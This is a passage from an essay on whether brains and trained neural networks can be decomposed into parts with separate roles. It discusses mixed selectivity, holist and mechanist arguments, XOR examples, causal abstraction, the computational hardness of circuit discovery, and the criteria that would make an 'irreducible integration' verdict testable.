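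Such mixtures can be useful. Let $a$ be 1 if the first object was a flower and 0 if not, and let $b$ be 1 in one version of the task and 0 in the other. Suppose the monkey should look left only if exactly one of the two is 1. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates the cases correctly, and a cell that responds to $a+b$ does not help. But if another cell responds to the product $ab$, the right answer is simply

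$$a + b - 2ab$$

When a population has many different mixtures of this nonlinear kind, later cells can make many distinctions by adding up their inputs. The population's dimension, the number of independent directions its activity occupies, measures this flexibility. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the prefrontal recordings reached the highest possible estimated dimension after Rigotti and colleagues enlarged the population by resampling. A simulated population with the same amount of noise, in which each cell responded to one thing, did not reach that maximum. Rigotti and colleagues also found that the dimension fell when the monkeys made mistakes.

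The population could still have parts. Rigotti and colleagues could read each aspect of the task from the population even after removing single cells' selectivity for it. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes a stronger claim, that such populations contain no distinct categories of cell.

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, looked for categories among 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice were turning a wheel to move a picture to the centre of a screen. The group estimated how strongly each neuron responded to eight variables, such as the side on which the picture appeared and the mouse's choice. They sorted the neurons within each region into clusters and checked whether these were more distinct than clusters in random data with the same averages and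 correlations. Only primary sensory areas passed this test. When the group pooled neurons from several regions, they did find clusters that reflected the large-scale organization of the cortex. Regions of the cortex may therefore have different roles even if the neurons within most regions don't fall into distinct types.

This is good evidence against neat categories, but weaker evidence of integration. The model explained only 16 per cent of the variation in an average neuron's activity, so the neurons might form groups based on something the model left out. A population can also have separable parts without clusters. If neurons respond to the picture's side and the mouse's choice in every possible proportion, they form no clusters, but one direction in the population's activity can still represent the side and another the choice. Claim (c), that a failed search in one basis is weak evidence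 of integration, therefore applies here too.

Researchers also disagree about how common mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear mixing in both regions. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* found that a single variable best explained the activity of 48 per cent of neurons and that the rest were mixed, though it notes that these shares depend partly on the task and on noise. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found pure and mixed neurons together in the prefrontal cortex. As a population, these neurons represented the decision that two numbers were the same or different in the same way whichever numbers were compared.

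### The dispute between holists and mechanists

A cell's role can also change from one moment to the next. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that cells in a monkey's visual system that respond to faces start with a code suited to detecting a face, then switch together to one suited to telling faces apart.

Philosophers disagree about whether we can still explain a system by its parts when the parts behave like this. Silberstein and Chemero argue that some explanations in neuroscience rely on a whole network's pattern of connections and how its activity changes over time, without assigning operations to parts. Rathkopf (2015), in *Network representation and complex systems*, calls a system non-decomposable if what any component does, even over a short time, depends on what many other individual components are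 doing.

One of Rathkopf's examples is an epidemic. Suppose three healthy friends could catch a disease. If they meet nobody else, their risk is zero. Otherwise, it depends on whether the people they meet are infected, so we can't predict what will happen to the three by studying them alone. The pattern of contacts in the whole population can explain more. A disease can spread fast even where most people meet only a small circle, because a few links between distant groups greatly shorten the chains connecting any two people. Another example is traffic, where we can better predict how busy a road is if we know how many of the shortest routes across the city use it.

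These are good explanations, but they don't support an integration verdict, because Rathkopf's definition is about how parts behave and an integration verdict is about their roles. Everyone in the epidemic model has the same role, catching the disease and passing it on, so there is no division of labour to discover. A road's traffic depends on the whole city, but its role is still to connect two junctions. By Rathkopf's definition, even the enzymes of fermentation might be non-decomposable, since each one's speed soon depends on what the others are producing.

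Burnston argues that the holists have refuted only atomism, the view that researchers can work out each part's function in isolation and then explain the whole system from those functions. Burnston's alternative, contextual decomposition, requires that we can say what a part does within a given context, and that different parts differ in how their functions change between contexts. For example, 94 per cent of cells in the visual area MT, long described as the brain's motion area, also respond to depth, and stimulating them can change an animal's judgments of depth. MT therefore has at least two functions, but its set of functions still differs from that of V4, another visual area.

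Burnston's main example is multiplexing, which in telecommunications means sending several signals through one channel. Neurons fire against a background rhythm, the local field potential, which is the combined electrical activity of about 10,000 neurons. Suppose a neuron fires ten times a second whether a picture is light or dark, but fires near the peaks of the rhythm for dark pictures and near the troughs for light ones. Only the timing of its firing would then distinguish the two.

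Canolty and colleagues found something similar in 2012. Their monkeys either reached for a target or moved a cursor using signals from an electrode in the motor cortex, and the same cells contributed to both tasks. A cell's firing followed the background rhythm differently in the two tasks, and each pattern returned whenever the monkeys repeated that task. Burnston concludes that the cells have one function in each context. He accepts that the multiplexing studies he cites are generally correlational, so they don't show that changing the rhythm would change what the cells do. Other experiments have intervened on rhythms. In mice, for example, disrupting the synchrony between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex impaired memory formation.

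### Whether the reply changes the subject

Burnston (2022), in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, reports Silberstein's objection that mechanists who make this move have weakened decomposition so much that they are describing the holists' view in mechanist vocabulary. Silberstein and Chemero present a similar dilemma in a follow-up to their original paper. If mechanistic explanation requires decomposition and localization, it often fails in complex biological systems, and if it does not require them, it may be trivial.

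Burnston answers that his view, unlike holism, requires researchers to look for the parts that recognize a new context and cause the system to reorganize for it. He compares such a system to a board where a ball bounces between pegs and a hidden lever rearranges the pegs. Pulling the lever changes every path the ball can take, but the lever and its gears explain the change.

A 2020 experiment on mice by Wu and colleagues shows that brain areas can have different roles in a task even though they interact. A mouse had to remember one stimulus, compare it with a second, and lick to the left if they matched and to the right if they did not. Disabling a motor area called ALM while the mouse waited for the second stimulus impaired performance, and disabling it for longer impaired performance more. If frontal areas made the comparison and then instructed ALM, as one hypothesis held, disabling ALM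 during the wait should have done no harm. Disabling the orbitofrontal cortex affected performance only while the first stimulus was present. ALM therefore does more than carry out a decision made elsewhere, and its role differs from that of the orbitofrontal cortex.

Burnston changes the standard. Near-decomposability requires parts to interact weakly, whereas contextual decomposition allows strong interactions as long as each part's role is clear in each context. A holist could therefore be right that the brain is not nearly decomposable even if Burnston is also right. But an integration verdict denies that the parts have separate roles at all, so the relevant alternative is contextual decomposition.

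The reply would be trivial if we could invent a new context whenever a part did something unexpected. Suppose we observe a system with 20 parts on 10,000 occasions. If five contexts are enough, we need to state at most 100 roles, and we can test them on the next occasion. If every occasion is its own context, we need to state 200,000 roles, and we can't use them to predict what happens next. Canolty and colleagues' result isn't trivial in this way, because the patterns recurred when the monkeys repeated a task. Burnston's view also allows an integration verdict to be true. He accepts that some systems may be so interconnected that we can never separate a mechanism from what came before it, and he regards this as an empirical question.

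### From living things to trained networks

These cases are no better a sample than those from trained networks. Fermentation, the nerve net and equipotentiality are in textbooks largely because someone overturned a famous view. If we count the first two as reversals and treat Lashley's verdict and mixed selectivity as still standing, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 3/6 that the next verdict will be overturned, the same as with no evidence. Counting Lashley's verdict as a reversal would raise this to 4/6. The choice of cases matters more than either figure, because we could also list overturned localizations, starting with zymase and the view that the hippocampus stores all memories.

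Living things may also have parts for a reason that does not apply to trained networks. In 1962 Herbert Simon imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces. Each time a watchmaker adds a piece, he has a 1 per cent chance of being interrupted, which makes whatever he is assembling fall apart. One builds each watch in a single run and finishes only $0.99^{1000}$ of his attempts, or about 4 in 100,000. The other builds stable units of ten pieces and finishes $0.99^{10}$ of them, or about 90 per cent. Simon argued that evolution similarly favours systems made of stable subassemblies. Training a network adjusts all the weights together and loses nothing if someone pauses it. A network may still develop parts for other reasons.

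A failed search for parts should be stronger evidence of integration in a network than in an organism. Chemists before Buchner probably destroyed the enzymes they were looking for, and Lashley's operations could cut fibres that were only passing through an area. In a network, researchers can record every activation, rerun the same input and change one number without altering the others. Other parts may still compensate for the change, but researchers can measure the compensation. They can also test a contextual decomposition directly by copying the activations that seem to signal one context into a run with a different context, then checking whether the other parts change roles as predicted.

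Both differences lower the chance that a verdict about a network is premature. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of biological systems have separable parts and nineteenth-century methods would miss them 90 per cent of the time. After a failed search, the probability that a system has separable parts is still about 89 per cent. If only half of trained networks have separable parts and modern methods would miss them 30 per cent of the time, that probability is about 23 per cent. Integration verdicts could therefore usually be premature in biology but usually correct in trained networks.

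However, the chance of missing a network's parts may be much higher than 30 per cent. Even with complete access to the activations, researchers do not know which directions to treat as parts. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of sparse autoencoder, and three missed almost all of the planted features when these were equally common. In the small networks that demonstrated superposition, overlap between features is interference, which the network suppresses with a threshold. But nonlinear mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex seems to be part of the computation. If trained networks also mix features because later layers need the combinations, a method that treats all mixing as interference could discard some of the parts it is meant to find.

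## Mathematical limits on decomposing a network

Only a mathematical proof could conclusively show that a network is irreducibly integrated. Several theorems seem to offer this kind of proof, but what they prove depends on what we count as a part, as a function of two bits can illustrate.

### Exclusive or

Let $a$ and $b$ be independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let $y$ be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This function is called exclusive or (XOR), written $y = a \oplus b$. If we learn the value of only one input, the probability that $y$ is 1 is still a half. So neither input alone carries any information about $y$, though together they determine it. The example of the monkey that had to look left used the same function, and no weighted sum of the inputs worked there.

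By that test, XOR looks as integrated as a function can be. But an engineer would build it from simple logic gates:

$$y = (a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } (a \text{ AND } b)$$

One gate detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the rest of the circuit combines the two results. We can state each gate's role without mentioning the others. If we hold the second gate at 0, the circuit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, as we would predict.

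Let $y$ be 1 if an odd number of 100 random bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing 99 of the bits reveals nothing about $y$, yet a chain of 99 XOR gates computes it by updating a running answer one bit at a time. A function can therefore depend on all its inputs jointly and still divide into parts with separate roles.

Whether a network counts as irreducibly integrated depends on which parts a decomposition may use. For example, XOR cannot be written as a sum of functions that each take only one input, and no later discovery can change that. But it is easy to build from AND, OR and NOT gates.

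If anything can count as a part, every network can be decomposed. We could write a table with one entry for each possible input and call each entry a part, since it gives the answer for its own input and does nothing otherwise. The table for XOR has four entries, and the table for 100 bits has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. By this standard every judgment of irreducible integration is false, so the claim that such judgments are usually premature would hold whatever evidence we found. If we allowed only sums of parts that each depend on one input variable, almost every such judgment about a useful network would be correct. The share of judgments that are premature therefore has no definite value until we specify what counts as a part.

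### Translations between networks and algorithms

Researchers can also widen the set of allowed parts by redescribing the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, consider when a network counts as carrying out an algorithm. They translate the network's activations into new variables, then group those variables into the algorithm's steps. The network carries out the algorithm if changing a step has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. They stress that whether a network meets this test depends on which translations we allow.

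In one example, a network sees two pairs of objects and has to report whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find these steps in groups of neurons, but they found them after rotating the axes of a layer's activation space, a modest change of description that keeps all distances the same.

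Allowing every reversible translation has a much more drastic effect. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that we can then match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Each layer has activations that would produce every possible output.
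- The algorithm's steps can be lined up with the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The proof also considers only interventions that insert values the network or the algorithm could reach on other inputs.

XOR shows how such a match can arise. Suppose a layer only copies $a$ and $b$, and later layers compute the answer, $y = a \oplus b$. Because $b = a \oplus y$, we can translate the layer's state from $(a, b)$ into $(a, y)$ without losing information, and the layer then seems to contain the answer. An intervention appears to confirm this. For the input $(0, 1)$, $y$ is 1. If we set $y$ to 0 and leave $a$ alone, translating back gives $(0, 0)$, and the later layers correctly output 0. The test succeeds even though the layer has computed nothing, because the translation itself computes the XOR.

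Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice, even in networks that could not solve the task. They gave language models with random weights sentences in which one of two friends gives something to the other, so that the next word should be the other friend's name. Once the researchers had trained a sufficiently powerful translation, interventions on these untrained models gave the result the algorithm predicted every time. With translations limited to rotations and reflections, the match became nearly perfect only after the model itself had been trained. The powerful translation gave a poor match when the researchers tested it on names they had not used to train it.

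This theorem shows that so many different decompositions can be matched to a network that finding a match is no evidence about the network. It does not support a judgment of integration, but it is a problem for anyone trying to overturn one, because the parts they report may exist only in the mapping used to match them to the network.

### Several explanations of one network

Even without elaborate translations, a network can have more than one good explanation. We can also write XOR as $(a \text{ AND NOT } b) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND NOT } a)$. A network that used both formulas and averaged the answers would contain two circuits, either of which could compute XOR alone.

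In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied small networks trained on toy tasks for which they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit had several interpretations (Yavuz 2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*). Because they studied only particular small networks, their results do not establish how common this ambiguity is in large ones.

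Yavuz looked for it in three language models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions. One of these, whose answer is Scar, first requires identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, here Simba, above the correct one. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

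Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. In the other 11, any two subsets that changed the answer shared at least one neuron. Searching the same 12 neurons again could not find non-overlapping subsets for those 11 cases, though a search that included other neurons might.

Non-uniqueness of this kind does not support integration either, since one working division is enough to overturn a verdict. The neurons' effects also mostly added up. Yavuz measured the interaction between neurons $i$ and $j$ as

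$$I(i,j) = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\})$$

where $\Delta$ is how far an intervention reduces the model's preference for the correct answer. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above the threshold, which was at least 5 per cent of the whole group's effect.

Explanations that fit equally well can still contradict each other. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the OR and AND gates of the first XOR formula both output 1, while the two bracketed terms of the other formula are both 0. Measuring the intermediate values would show which formula a network uses. We can use either of two explanations if no measurement or intervention can distinguish them, but both may be wrong if researchers haven't run the test that would.

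### Factors that data alone cannot identify

An older impossibility theorem is about the data a network learns from. Work on disentangled representations tries to recover, without labels, the separate factors behind a set of examples, such as the shape and position of an object in a picture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible in general. If there are at least two independent factors with a continuous distribution, infinitely many other sets of factors would produce exactly the same data, including sets in which each new factor depends on all the old ones.

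Bits give a simple analogue. If $a$ and $b$ are independent fair coin flips and $y = a \oplus b$, then $a$ and $y$ are also independent fair coin flips. We could treat $a$ and $b$ as basic and $y$ as their mixture, or treat $a$ and $y$ as basic and $b = a \oplus y$ as their mixture. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, however much we collect.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, much as sparse autoencoders can find different features from different random starts. Without labels, the researchers could not tell which models had separated the factors well.

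The theorem is another non-uniqueness result. It assumes that separate factors exist and shows that examples alone cannot identify them. A researcher studying a trained network can also inspect its weights and intervene on it.

Additional assumptions can make the factors recoverable. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for structure that real data may have. For example, when each observation is a weighted sum of independent sources, statisticians can often recover the sources, provided their distributions are not bell curves. Sparse autoencoders rely on the related assumption that activations are sums of a few features.

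### A search too costly to finish

A unique decomposition could still be too hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computation needed to find circuits grows with network size. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that still gives the network's answer when all the others are removed. In one of the problems they studied, the task is to take a network, one input and a number $u$, and either find a sufficient circuit of at most $u$ neurons or report that there is none.

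They proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but no fast method can find one in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but 100 neurons have about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ subsets, and testing a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years. Clever methods can skip most subsets in favourable cases.

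Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network, and no fast method always gets close to it. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to work on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some circuits seem faithful on a test set but fail on other inputs.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that other searches are easy. Fast methods can find the neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and not to another. They can also find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which may include unnecessary neurons but has at least one that it needs. One way to find such a circuit is to remove the network's neurons one at a time until the answer changes. The neurons present just before that change form a quasi-minimal circuit. The answer must change at some point, because the whole network gives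 the right answer and we can assume that an empty one does not. A network of 1,000 neurons therefore needs at most 1,000 tests.

These are worst-case results for multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that also form part of language models. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Researchers can also convert the search for a single input into a standard logic problem, which existing software often handles well in practice.

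The computational hardness of finding a circuit is not evidence of integration, because a circuit can exist even if nobody can find it. Hardness also makes a failed search weaker evidence of integration, even when the search uses the right basis. This supports and extends claim (c), that failing to find parts in one basis is weak evidence of integration.

Computational hardness also weakens the inductive rule's prediction that later work will overturn a new verdict, because a false verdict can go uncorrected forever if finding the parts takes too long.

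### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Finding a network's parts might not be enough, because people also have to understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the hope that people can do so the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. It applies to intelligences whose inner workings contain explanatory knowledge, up to a complexity limit that the paper leaves for others to define. Under the strong form, humans can understand everything important for such an intelligence's behaviour. Under the weak form, they can understand most of its important behaviour.

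Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the principle without arguing for it, though they think interpretability research can succeed only if at least its weak form is true. They compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, but simulating something is different from understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could work through all of a language model's arithmetic by hand and still not understand why it gave its answer.

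Past successes, such as explaining the network that learned modular addition, could not prove the strong form of the principle, because it covers everything important, including the workings of systems that nobody has built yet. To support the weak form, we would need to know what share of important behaviour researchers have explained. We can't work that out from a list of successes, because it leaves out the behaviour they haven't explained.

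The successes are also biased towards ideas people already had. Researchers could recognize the method for modular addition because they knew the trigonometric identities it uses. If a network used an idea that no human has, researchers might see only a feature they could not label or part of their dictionary's reconstruction error, and they would be unlikely to publish it as a discovery.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for ideas that a machine uses but nobody can translate into human terms. Suppose a network predicts whether a protein will be stable by adding up the contributions of 50 features. Each feature responds to a fixed property of the protein and contributes to the answer in the same way whatever the others do. Researchers can switch off any feature and predict exactly how the answer will change. If 45 of these features accounted for most of the prediction, and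 nobody could ever understand the properties they respond to, both forms of the principle would fail. Yet the network would be fully decomposable, so it would be wrong to judge it irreducibly integrated.

Explanatory Optimism could also be true of a system that has no division of labour. The epidemic in Rathkopf's example has none, yet we can understand how it spreads. Knowing whether the principle is true therefore would not tell us how often judgments of irreducible integration are premature.

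### What makes a verdict testable

To test a claim that a network is irreducibly integrated, investigators have to specify what kind of parts it rules out. "This network has no parts" is too vague, but "no group of neurons in this layer has a separate role" could be tested if they also defined a separate role. They could define it by limiting how much a part's effect may depend on the other parts, as Yavuz did for pairs of neurons.

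It also has to specify how accurate an explanation must be, since an explanation simpler than the network will usually miss something. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that under the usual definition of causal abstraction, an algorithm either matches a network or does not, which makes partial explanations hard to assess. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that we have to choose how to measure accuracy as well as the level.

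Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how much the measure of importance can matter. Setting 12 neurons in a small model to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied from question to question.

Investigators must limit the explanation's length to exclude the table that lists every input. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about theories of learning, comparing one that described everything to a map as big as the world. The limit must also cover any translation, because a three-line algorithm is not a short explanation if connecting it to the network takes a second large network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled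 way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy, so investigators have to choose a limit and state it before they see the results.

If we limit the length of an explanation, we can prove that most functions have none that qualifies. A function that takes 20 bits and returns one bit has a table of 1,048,576 answers. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ such functions and far fewer short descriptions, so under any fixed way of writing descriptions, fewer than one function in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than its table. But these functions are mostly random, whereas trained networks usually learn from data with regularities. Memorized facts, such as the athletes' sports, may lack such regularities, but like the telephone directory, they can require a long description without being integrated.

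Finally, the investigators need to state how they searched and what assumptions their method requires. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists such assumptions for several methods. For instance, researchers who copy activations from one run into another assume that the circuit they target includes every relevant pathway and that the copying does not activate a dormant one. An exhaustive search can settle the question for the parts it covers. If the search was partial, researchers can plant parts and test how often the search misses them.

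Someone might have claimed, for example, that no set of 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B could account for 90 per cent of its preference for the right verb after a singular or plural subject, and reported a search that ranked neurons by integrated gradients. This claim specifies the parts, the accuracy, the size limit and the search, and Arora and colleagues' circuits would have refuted it. But it concerns only size. A judgment of irreducible integration would also have to specify how far one neuron's effect may depend on the others before their roles no longer count as separate.
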